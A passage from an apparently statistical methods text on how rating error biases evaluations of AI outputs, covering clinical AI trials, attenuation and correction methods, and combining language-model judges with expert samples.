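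Differential error could have had the opposite effect. The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write it down would look careless. This could matter most for history-taking, which had the largest reduction in errors, from an implied rate of about 28% without the tool to 19% with it. Suppose that 10% of histories were actually inadequate in both groups and the raters noticed 90% of those. The same two rates would appear if the raters passed 79% of the adequate histories in the shorter notes and 89% in the longer ones. Because that gap is big, longer notes probably don't explain the whole effect, but they could explain part of it. They are a less obvious explanation for the drop in wrongly prescribed medicines.

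Korom and colleagues also had two language models rate the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 21.5% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1's ratings, and 12.7% fewer according to the physicians'. Random rating errors shrink the measured effect, and GPT-4.1 may make fewer of them than the physicians. But clinicians with the tool had spent weeks responding to criticism from a related model, and may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

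Each clinician saw hundreds of patients, so the visits were not independent either. A model that accounted for this, the clinic and some patient characteristics gave nearly the same results for diagnosis and treatment. But the reduction in history-taking errors fell from 32% to 25%, and the result for tests was no longer statistically significant. The model has no term for the physician who rated each visit, which does little harm if each rater received a random mix of visits from both groups.

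*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in Penda's clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. An expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits for quality. They rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the notes higher when the clinician had the tool, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for all three.

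The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Leaving sampling error aside, the panel can't have wrongly objected to more than 4.2% of the good warnings, because the Rogan-Gladen formula would then give a negative rate of bad warnings. The true rate could still be higher than 4.2% if the panel missed many bad warnings.

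The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and emergency care. Researchers telephoned the patients, and two panel members independently reviewed every reported event, with a third to settle disagreements. Such reviews mainly remove false alarms, which is sensible for a rare outcome. If the tool had halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have raised the observed rates to about 3% and 2%.

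Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If failures were more common in clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

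Experts rated the care higher, but the trial found no clear benefit to patients. The ratings could still be right. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a halving of treatment failures, and their interval, which runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, is compatible with a benefit. Many errors in primary care also do no harm within two weeks, because most patients recover anyway.

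Patients' behaviour can contradict expert judgment. In the study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who had received a medicine the raters judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they left with the medicine they expected. If so, an outcome that counts return visits could improve when prescribing gets worse.

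## Using expert ratings as an explanatory variable

Random error in accuracy scores causes bias when an analyst uses the scores to explain something else, such as what people decide after reading an answer. It does not bias the difference between two systems' average scores.

Suppose a researcher shows each of the 200 chatbot answers to a group of readers, asks them ten questions about what they would do next, and counts their good decisions. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 2.0 good decisions. The researcher doesn't know the true accuracy, so the analysis uses pharmacists' scores instead.

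### Attenuation

An answer with a very high score is usually better than average, but rating error has usually raised its score as well. In the earlier accuracy example, one pharmacist's scores had a consistency of 0.33, so an answer that scores 1.2 points above that pharmacist's average is only about 0.4 points better than the average answer. Its readers make 0.8 more good decisions, not the 2.4 expected if the answer really were 1.2 points better, and the estimated slope is 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.67.

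In general, if the score is *x* = *t* + *e* and the outcome is *y* = *a* + *bt* + *u*, then

estimated slope = covariance of *x* and *y* ÷ variance of *x* = *b* × var(*t*) ÷ (var(*t*) + var(*e*)) = true slope × reliability.

Epidemiologists call this shrinkage *attenuation*. The formula assumes that the error *e* is unrelated to the true accuracy and to anything else that affects the outcome. An error that is the same for every answer does not change the slope. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues with a true slope of 0.50, adding one point to every score left the estimate at 0.49, while random error reduced it to 0.29.

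Rating more answers does not reduce attenuation, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on common myths about measurement error. With 20,000 answers, the researcher would still get an estimate of 0.67, but a very precise one. Attenuation can't create an association where there is none, because zero times any reliability is still zero. But it makes a real association harder to detect, and with a reliability of 0.33 the researcher needs roughly three times as many answers as with error-free ratings.

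Attenuation shrinks the average estimated slope toward zero over many studies, but a single small study can still overestimate the slope by chance. If researchers report only their statistically significant results, many of the reported slopes will be overestimates.

### Which reliability applies

The correct reliability depends on who rated what:

| Who rates the answers | Error variance | Reliability | Estimated slope |
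|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist rates all of them | 0.60 | 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A different pharmacist rates each one | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.30 ÷ 1.00 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The same three rate all of them, and the analyst averages their scores | 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20 | 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 | 1.2 |

If one strict pharmacist rates every answer, all the scores drop by the same amount and the slope doesn't change. If a different pharmacist rates each answer, strictness varies between answers and adds random error to the scores. If three pharmacists rate every answer, their strictness shifts all the average scores equally, and averaging cancels much of their remaining error.

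In a split design, where five pharmacists each rate a random 40 answers, the slope would again be about 0.6. Adding a term for each pharmacist would raise it to about 0.67, because the model would then compare only answers that the same person rated.

### Yes/no ratings

A yes/no label can be right most of the time and still hide half of an effect. Suppose 7% of answers are unsafe, and a pharmacist has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. After an unsafe answer, 30% of readers make a harmful decision, compared with 10% after a safe one. Among 2,000 answers:

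| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 98 | 93 | 20.3% |
| Marked safe | 42 | 1,767 | 10.5% |

The pharmacist is right about 93% of the answers, but nearly half of those marked unsafe are safe. The estimated difference is therefore 9.8 points instead of the true 20. It equals the true difference multiplied by the share of truly unsafe answers among those marked unsafe minus the share among those marked safe, which is 51.3% − 2.3% = 49%.

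When the marks are the explanatory variable, the factor depends on how common unsafe answers are, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. When the same marks were the outcome, it was sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.65, regardless of how common unsafe answers were. If half the answers were unsafe, the difference estimated from the same pharmacist's marks would be about 14 points.

### When the bias does not run towards zero

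Random error in a single score or yes/no mark makes a result too small on average, but there are several exceptions. Researchers often argue, too broadly, that rating error can only have made their result too small.

Rating errors that are linked to the outcome can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose unsafe answers have no effect on readers, and 11.4% of readers make a harmful decision whether the answer is safe or unsafe. Suppose also that the pharmacist learns what readers decided before rating the answers, and that this affects the ratings. Among safe answers, the pharmacist wrongly flags 13% of those followed by a harmful decision and 4% of the rest. The harmful-decision rates are then about 20% for flagged answers and 10% for the others, the same as in the table above, where the effect was real.

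Hiding the readers' decisions from the pharmacist prevents hindsight bias, but van Smeden and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the rating errors are unrelated to the outcome. For example, a confident tone might lead pharmacists to overlook a dangerous mistake and readers to follow the advice. The answers marked safe would then include the most persuasive dangerous ones, and the estimated effect could shrink to zero or even change sign.

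Labels from a language model can be 95% accurate and still badly bias an analysis if their errors are related to the variables in it, according to a result by Ludwig and colleagues cited in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026). The same applies to labels from experts.

When a field has more than two categories, rating errors can cause bias in either direction. Suppose 10% of readers make a harmful decision after an answer with no fault or a mild one, and 40% do after an answer with a severe fault. There are 100 mild and 100 severe answers, and pharmacists mark 40 of the severe ones as mild. The "mild" group then has 140 answers and a harmful-decision rate of (100 × 10% + 40 × 40%) ÷ 140 = 19%. Mild faults appear to nearly double the rate from 10%, although they have no effect.

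An unreliable rating also works poorly as a control variable. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether longer answers lead to better decisions. Length itself has no effect, but longer answers tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.5). For each standard deviation of length, the model shows:

| Control for accuracy | Apparent effect of length, in good decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
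| One pharmacist's scores | 0.40 |
| Average of three pharmacists' scores | 0.26 |
| True accuracy | 0 |

A paper that "adjusted for accuracy" using one pharmacist's scores would have removed only about a quarter of the false effect. A similar problem arises when a model contains two related ratings and one is much less reliable than the other. In the mouth cancer study, a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.89 for accuracy and 0.48 for clarity. If accuracy and clarity both affected readers, and clearer answers tended to be more accurate, a model with both ratings would probably attribute part of clarity's effect to accuracy.

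### One expert who rates both variables

If the same expert rates both the explanatory variable and the outcome, the expert's general impression of the output can make the two scores correlated. Suppose a pharmacist scores each answer for accuracy and for how likely a reader is to follow it, and that these two properties are unrelated. Each score has a variance of 0.90, of which 0.30 comes from the property itself, 0.30 from whether the pharmacist likes the answer, and 0.30 from other error. Because the liking affects both scores, they have a covariance of 0.30, and regressing one on the other gives a slope of 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.33, although the true slope is zero.

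Correcting for attenuation would make this worse, because dividing the estimated slope of 0.33 by the reliability of 0.33 gives a slope of 1.0. The same problem occurs with questionnaires in epidemiology. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists it as one of the exceptions to the rule that measurement error biases estimates towards zero, and gives the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness on the same form.

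The simplest remedy is to have one pharmacist rate accuracy and another rate the outcome. The false slope then disappears if the two pharmacists' personal preferences are unrelated, but some of it will remain if all pharmacists prefer long answers.

When experts barely agree, the choice of rater can matter a great deal. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) had 16 primary care doctors rate draft replies to patients, some written by GPT-4 and some by clinic staff. The doctors rated each draft's information content and its usability, meaning whether they would rather use it than start from a blank page. The ICC was 0.11 for information content and 0.012 for usability. Even if content fully determined usability, one doctor's content score and another doctor's usability rating would correlate at only about √(0.11 × 0.012)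 = 0.04. If the correlation between a doctor's own two ratings were much higher, it would mostly reflect that doctor's taste.

### What people did after reading AI answers

Few studies link the rated properties of AI answers to what people then did, and many record only opinions. In research on AI-drafted replies to patients, for example, "usefulness" often means that clinicians believed they could send a draft or use it as a starting point, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

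In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' decisions on written questions rather than real patients. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

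| Situation | At least one passage marked as supporting | No passage marked as supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The marks predict the decisions strongly, but the same physician supplied both. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged the passages generously and been more willing to switch. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this with an instruction above every item to judge the passages separately from whether the answer was correct. They acknowledge that they did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally, and that the figures for wrong answers are based on only 48 decisions.

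The analysis accounts for repeated decisions by the same physician, but not for errors in the marks. The physician's own mark is the right variable for testing whether physicians defer to CORA when they *believe* that its sources support it. But for testing whether *better citations* lead to better decisions, the mark is an error-prone measurement, and its errors are linked to the outcome. Chanda and colleagues note that no source could truly support a wrong answer. By that reasoning, all 23 judgments of support in the second row were mistaken, and in 15 of those cases the physician gave up a correct answer.

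The existing data allow a better test of whether citations matter. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions, so an analyst could predict each physician's decision from the other two physicians' ratings. This would prevent a physician's private impression from influencing both the ratings and the decision being predicted, though noise in the ratings would still bias the estimated effect toward zero (attenuation).

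Shekar and colleagues sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy, and asked lay participants to imagine being the patient and rate how likely they were to follow the advice. The average ratings were 4.00 for high-accuracy answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Shekar and colleagues treat their four physicians' ratings as the ground truth. They call the small number of raters a minor limitation because they reduced the scores to two groups. This reasoning is doubtful, because an answer near the boundary can change groups if one physician changes one mark. Van Smeden and colleagues also warn that cutting a scale into categories can turn random error into error linked to the outcome. If only 80% of the answers in each group belonged there, and the errors were otherwise random, the observed difference would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times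 the true one. The corrected difference would then be 0.25 points instead of 0.15, which is still small.

### Regression calibration

*Regression calibration* reverses attenuation by dividing the estimated slope by an estimate of the reliability. In *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, Keogh and White (2014) describe a version that does not require anyone to know the true values, only a second measurement of at least some of the outputs. If Pharmacists 3 and 4 have both scored the 200 answers, the steps are:

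1. Regress the readers' decisions on Pharmacist 3's scores. The slope is 0.67.
2. Regress Pharmacist 4's scores on Pharmacist 3's, along with any other explanatory variables in the main model. The two sets of scores have only the true accuracy in common, so this slope estimates the reliability, 0.33.
3. Divide the first slope by the second: 0.67 ÷ 0.33 = 2.0.
4. Calculate a new interval that allows for uncertainty in both slopes, using a formula or a bootstrap.

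If the 95% interval for the uncorrected slope runs from 0.38 to 0.95, the interval for the corrected slope runs from roughly 1 to 3. Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, regression calibration removes bias but "cannot increase the underlying power" of a study, as *Home Endotoxin Exposure and Wheeze in Infants* puts it. Averaging the two pharmacists' scores first is better because it raises the reliability to 0.50 and leaves less bias to correct.

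The method assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. If Pharmacist 3 supplied both, any lasting opinions he or she had about particular answers would affect both sets of scores. In the earlier breakdown of the residual, a pharmacist's two ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.83, so the corrected slope would be only 0.67 ÷ 0.83 = 0.80. If two pharmacists supplied the ratings, a preference they shared would have a similar effect. The correlation between the errors can't be estimated from repeated ratings, so Keogh and White suggest repeating the correction with several assumed values for it.

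Regression calibration also assumes that the rating is related to the outcome only through the true value. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* shows that the method can fail badly. It estimated the association between deep abdominal fat and insulin resistance, using waist size as a stand-in for the fat. The estimate was 27% with the best available measurement of fat, 30% with uncorrected waist size, and 67% with waist size after standard regression calibration. Waist size is probably related to insulin resistance in other ways too, so there was little attenuation to reverse. The same could happen with accuracy scores that partly reflect a confident tone, if tone also affects what readers do.

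### Simulation-extrapolation

*Simulation-extrapolation* adds even more random error to the scores, observes how the slope falls, and works backwards to a score with no error. The analyst needs to know the error variance, which is 0.60 for one pharmacist. In the usual procedure, a computer adds random numbers with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that variance, estimates the slope 100 times at each level and averages the results:

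| Added error, as a multiple of the original | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The analyst then fits a curve through these points and extends it to −1, where no error would remain. The usual choice, a quadratic curve, gives 1.08, little more than half of the true 2.0, because the real relationship rises much more steeply than the curve as the error approaches zero. Averaging the ratings of three pharmacists leaves less error to correct, and the estimate is then 1.69.

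*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) reports the same weakness. Across the simulated datasets, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for simulation-extrapolation. Nab and Groenwold also applied both methods to the association between blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6.

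| Method | Rise in creatinine per 10 mmHg (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 (0.14 to 2.23) |
| Regression calibration | 2.04 (0.22 to 4.23) |
| Simulation-extrapolation | 1.67 (0.15 to 3.29) |

Nab and Groenwold recommend regression calibration, but it became unstable in their simulations when reliability was 0.2 or less. Ratings from a single expert are often that unreliable. With small samples or very low reliability, the uncorrected slope could be closer to the true value on average, because the corrected slope varied so much. Adding raters is a better remedy in such cases.

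### Bias analysis

A researcher without a second rating or a validation sample can still correct the result under a range of plausible error rates, as in the earlier table of unsafe rates for three values of specificity. Epidemiologists call this *quantitative bias analysis*. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 software tools for the method but reports that it remains uncommon. In a review it cites of 565 medical papers, 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it.

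The inputs are *bias parameters*, such as sensitivity and specificity, or the reliability of a score. They come from earlier studies or expert judgment, because the data can't supply them. In the yes/no example, the pharmacist marked 9.55% of answers unsafe and the observed difference in harmful decisions was 9.8 points. The corrected difference, in points, would be:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.50 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
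|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.97 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

Specificity matters a great deal here, as it did when the marks were the outcome. It cannot be below about 0.90, because there would then have been more false alarms than flags. Sensitivity hardly matters, because the unsafe answers the pharmacist missed are a tiny share of the large group marked safe.

A *probabilistic* bias analysis replaces the grid with a distribution. The analyst decides which values are most likely, draws thousands of combinations at random, corrects the result using each one and reports the spread. That spread must also include ordinary sampling error, or the interval will be too narrow. The interval can be very wide. The earlier pilot study with 20 answers and three pharmacists put the reliability of one pharmacist's scores between 0.06 and 0.62, so the corrected slope could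 be anywhere from 1.1 to 11.

A *tipping-point* analysis looks for the error rates that would overturn the conclusion. No value in the grid overturns it, because the grid assumes that the pharmacist's error rates are the same whatever the readers decide, and under that assumption every corrected difference is larger than the observed one. To find a tipping point, the analyst has to let specificity differ by outcome. In the hindsight example, false-alarm rates of 13% and 4% were enough to produce the whole observed difference with no true difference. A gap that large is plausible if the pharmacist knew what the readers had decided. If the pharmacist didn't know, something like tone or length would have to strongly influence both the pharmacist and the readers.

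## Combining expert and automated ratings in one analysis

More expert ratings would help with most of the problems described so far, but experts' time is limited. At three minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 500 hours to rate 10,000 chatbot answers. Researchers often have an automated judge rate all the answers and have experts rate only a sample, using the same rubric. Many then use the expert ratings only to check that the judge is good enough, and analyse the judge's ratings as if they were correct. The expert ratings are more useful when the analysis uses them to correct for the judge's errors.

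### How closely judges match experts

HealthBench compares its judge with physicians using *macro F1*, the average of the agreement on "met" and on "not met". Pharmacists 1 and 2, who agreed on 46% of "unsafe" marks and 96% of "safe" ones, would have a macro F1 of 0.71. Borgohain and Mariathas report 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the judge OpenAI chose for HealthBench in 2025. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

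Newer judges score close to this level. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 on the same data, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another. GPT-4.1 is also still in use, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used it to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions.

Two other evaluations from 2025 gave similar results. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, the ICC was 0.47 between clinicians and a panel of language models, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations, an automated judge agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, and experts agreed with each other in 71%.

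In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested automated judges for VERA-MH, an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Language models played the users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five fields, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians, and 0.77 to 0.82 between each of the four judges and the clinicians' majority rating.

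The comparison here favours the judges, which look slightly better than the clinicians. They are compared with the majority rating of three clinicians, which contains less random error than one clinician's rating. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76. GPT-4o is in half of the pairs among four raters, so its agreement with a single clinician was probably about 0.75.

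The judges also missed some of the most serious failures. The majority of clinicians rated the potential for harm as high 106 times, and the judges gave the same rating in 77% to 85% of those cases. The clinicians and the researchers all worked for one mental health company, and the clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less with each other and with the judges.

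Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied replies to imaginary users with psychosis. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each of 64 replies, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three language models then answered the same questions, and their kappa with the settled human labels was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding two weaker judges did not improve on the best one. The majority vote matched the human labels very closely on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (0.97) but poorly on whether it embellished a delusion (0.34).

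Clinicians helped write the questions, but neither rater had clinical training. The results therefore show how closely a judge matches two careful laypeople in applying the written criteria. The study did not test whether psychiatrists would give the same answers.

Model judges can also give the same text different ratings when the instructions are identical. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low consistency across such repeated ratings, although newer and larger models did better. The VERA-MH judges were very consistent, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs. High consistency rules out large random errors but not systematic ones, as it does for a pharmacist who rates the same answers twice.

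### Why matching the experts is not enough

Researchers often accept an automated judge if it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out such a test using 159 answers and three senior physicians. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition can make it easier for a judge to pass with a smaller validation set, because the interval is wider.

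Even a stricter test of this kind would not show that a judge is accurate. Suppose each pharmacist is right about 90% of answers and makes mistakes independently of the others, so that two pharmacists agree on 82%. A judge that also agrees with each pharmacist on 82% of answers could be right about 92% of them, if it never makes the same mistake as a pharmacist, or only 72%, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds more of its own.

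Two judges can also both agree well with the experts and still give different scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B agree with HealthBench's physicians about equally well, but *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma scored the model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 had on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions. The judges graded different runs of the model, but the paper gives good reasons for attributing the gap to the judges. If so, at least one of them is off by more than three points on the full benchmark.

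### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert sample to measure the judge's error and then removes that error from the judge's result. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 10,000 chatbot answers are unsafe:

1. The judge rates all 10,000 answers and flags 8%.
2. The researcher draws 500 of the answers at random, and pharmacists rate them without seeing the judge's marks. They flag 55 (11%).
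3. The judge flagged 40 of the same 500 (8%), so its rate in the sample is 3 points too low.
4. The researcher adds the 3 points to the judge's overall rate.

As a formula,

corrected rate = judge's rate in all answers + (experts' rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample) = 8% + (11% − 8%) = 11%.

The corrected rate equals the pharmacists' own rate because the judge flagged the same share of the sample as of the whole set. If the judge had flagged 9% of the sample, the sample would probably contain slightly more unsafe answers than the whole set, and the corrected rate would be 8% + (11% − 9%) = 10%.

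When comparing systems, the researcher should make the correction separately for each one. Suppose half of the answers come from system A and half from system B, and the judge flags 8% of each. In samples of 250 answers from each system, the pharmacists flag 14% of A's answers and 8% of B's. Separate corrections give 14% and 8%, while a single correction of 3 points would give 11% for both and hide the difference. Separate corrections are less precise, however, and the standard error of the 6-point difference would be about 2.4 points.

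### When the judge saves expert time

For *N* answers in total and *n* in the expert sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

variance of the judge's marks ÷ *N* + variance of (expert's mark − judge's mark) ÷ *n*.

The first term is tiny when the judge has rated 10,000 answers. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. With marks coded as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the difference is 0 whenever they agree. The table keeps the pharmacists' 55 flags and the judge's 40, and varies how many answers both of them flagged:

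| Flagged by both | Agreement | Standard error | Expert ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 96% | 0.90 points | 1,200 |
| 30 | 93% | 1.21 points | 670 |
| 15 | 87% | 1.63 points | 370 |

The 500 expert ratings alone give a standard error of 1.40 points. Adding the judge in the first row therefore reduces the standard error as much as 700 extra expert ratings would. Adding the judge in the last row makes the estimate less precise, even though that judge agrees with the pharmacists on 87% of answers. When unsafe answers are rare, a judge needs very high agreement to be useful. Here, a judge that flagged nothing would agree with the pharmacists on 89% of answers and add no information.

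A weighted version prevents a weak judge from doing harm:

corrected rate = experts' rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate in all answers − judge's rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's marks from it. The best weight is close to the covariance of the two sets of marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks. In the second row of the table it is 0.70, which lowers the standard error to 1.13 points. In the last row it is 0.29, and the standard error of 1.36 is only slightly better than without a judge. With the best weight, the share of expert ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', or 36% in the second row and 6% in the last.

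The unweighted correction can make estimates less accurate when the automated judge is weak. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested it on news sentences, social media comments and reports of protests, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. For the comments and the protest reports, correcting any of the three models' labels gave larger errors than using the human labels alone. The typical error for the comments was 5.7 to 6.3 percentage points with a model's corrected labels and 5.2 with only the human labels.

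Asking the models for probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error in every comparison. When the researcher keeps only the label, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both become "unsafe", though the first is much more likely to be wrong. For the comments and the protest reports, the results improved further when the researchers used the sampled human labels to learn how much to rely on the model. Combined with probabilities, this approach did better than human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

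### Samples with unequal probabilities

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, includes this learning step and extends the correction to regressions. It also allows the researcher to sample some answers more heavily than others. Wang and Li write the corrected value for one answer as

*g* + (*S* ÷ *π*) × (*y* − *g*).

Here *g* is the predicted rating, *y* is the expert's rating, *S* is 1 if an expert rated the answer and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability that the researcher sampled the answer for expert rating. An answer that no expert rated keeps its prediction. A rated answer that had a 1 in 25 chance of selection represents 25 answers, so the formula multiplies its correction by 25.

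Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 10,000 answers and clears 9,200. The researcher wants experts to see more of the flagged ones, and samples 1 in 5 of those and 1 in 25 of the rest:

| Judge's mark | Answers | Sampled | Experts mark unsafe | Judge's errors | Each stands for | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 800 | 160 | 120 | 40 false alarms | 5 | −200 |
| Safe | 9,200 | 368 | 20 | 20 missed | 25 | +500 |

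The corrected total is 800 − 200 + 500 = 1,100 unsafe answers, or 11%. An analyst who ignored the sampling probabilities would count 40 false alarms and 20 missed unsafe answers, conclude that the judge flags too much, and lower the estimated unsafe rate from 8% to about 4%.

This is why the researcher has to know each answer's probability of being selected for expert rating. If a pharmacist picks answers that "look interesting", nobody knows how many other answers each one stands for. Every answer also needs some chance of being selected. If experts check only the answers the judge flagged, the researcher will learn about false alarms but nothing about the dangers the judge missed. Experts who decline to rate difficult answers cause a subtler version of the problem, because those answers are then less likely to be rated than the researcher planned.

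The prediction *g* usually comes from a model that uses the judge's ratings and other information, such as which system wrote the answer. The researcher fits this model to some of the expert-rated answers and applies it to others, so that an answer's own expert rating never influences its prediction. If the rating is the outcome in a regression, the researcher uses the corrected values in place of the ratings. If the rating is an explanatory variable, putting corrected values into an ordinary regression would cause attenuation, so the method instead corrects the equations used to calculate the slopes.

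Neither method assumes anything about the judge's errors. A judge could be biased against one system, or even give random ratings, and the estimates would still be right on average in large samples.

These methods estimate the result the researcher would get if the experts rated everything. The estimate therefore includes the experts' errors, including any that they all share, such as those from an outdated reference sheet. An analyst who knows the experts' error rates can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction afterwards. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.95, an estimated rate of 11% becomes (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65 = 9.2%.

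### Three or more imperfect ratings

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method that needs no reference labels. It uses at least three imperfect ratings of every output, which can come from language models, people or both. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it estimates each rater's error rates from patterns of agreement, but it allows those rates to vary with features of the text, such as length or topic.

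The method then converts each mark into a number that is right on average:

*M* = (mark − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, an "unsafe" mark becomes 0.95 ÷ 0.75 = 1.27 and a "safe" mark becomes −0.05 ÷ 0.75 = −0.07. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average exactly 1 over the truly unsafe answers and 0 over the truly safe ones. Their average over all answers is the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

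With three raters, the method combines the values as

*M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃.

This combination also averages 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates barely affect it. The analysis uses the combination in place of the unknown true label.

The method depends on the assumption that raters make their errors independently once the true label and the recorded features are fixed. Recording features helps when some answers are harder to rate. For example, if all three judges make more mistakes on long answers, the method can estimate separate error rates for long and short ones.

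The method can't account for a danger that none of the judges recognises. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe, 4% because of interactions with herbal remedies and 6% for other reasons. All three judges overlook the herbal interactions and rate those answers exactly as they would safe ones. The method will estimate that 6% of answers are unsafe, with a narrow confidence interval, and that the judges have high sensitivity.

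As with the Dawid-Skene model, three raters are too few to test the assumption. Four raters can produce 16 patterns of marks, which gives 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, so the observed frequencies could contradict the model in six ways. A second test is to repeat the analysis with different sets of three raters. If the assumption holds, the results should differ only by chance. Egami and Shin warn that passing these tests does not prove independence. For example, the data would fit the model perfectly if a fourth judge also overlooked the herbal remedies.

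It is better to choose raters that are likely to make different mistakes. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different companies, varying the instructions, and including people who haven't seen the models' ratings. Models from the same company can be grouped, and the method then requires independence only between groups.

Their tests show how much the assumption matters. In a simulation with independent errors, 95% confidence intervals from a majority vote of three labels contained the true value 2% of the time, while intervals from the new method contained it 95% of the time. They then used labels from three language models for 1,412 online complaints in China to study whether officials reported accusations of wrongdoing to their superiors.

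| Labels used | Estimated coefficient | Intervals that contain the expert result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | |
| One language model at a time | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Egami and Shin's method, no expert labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

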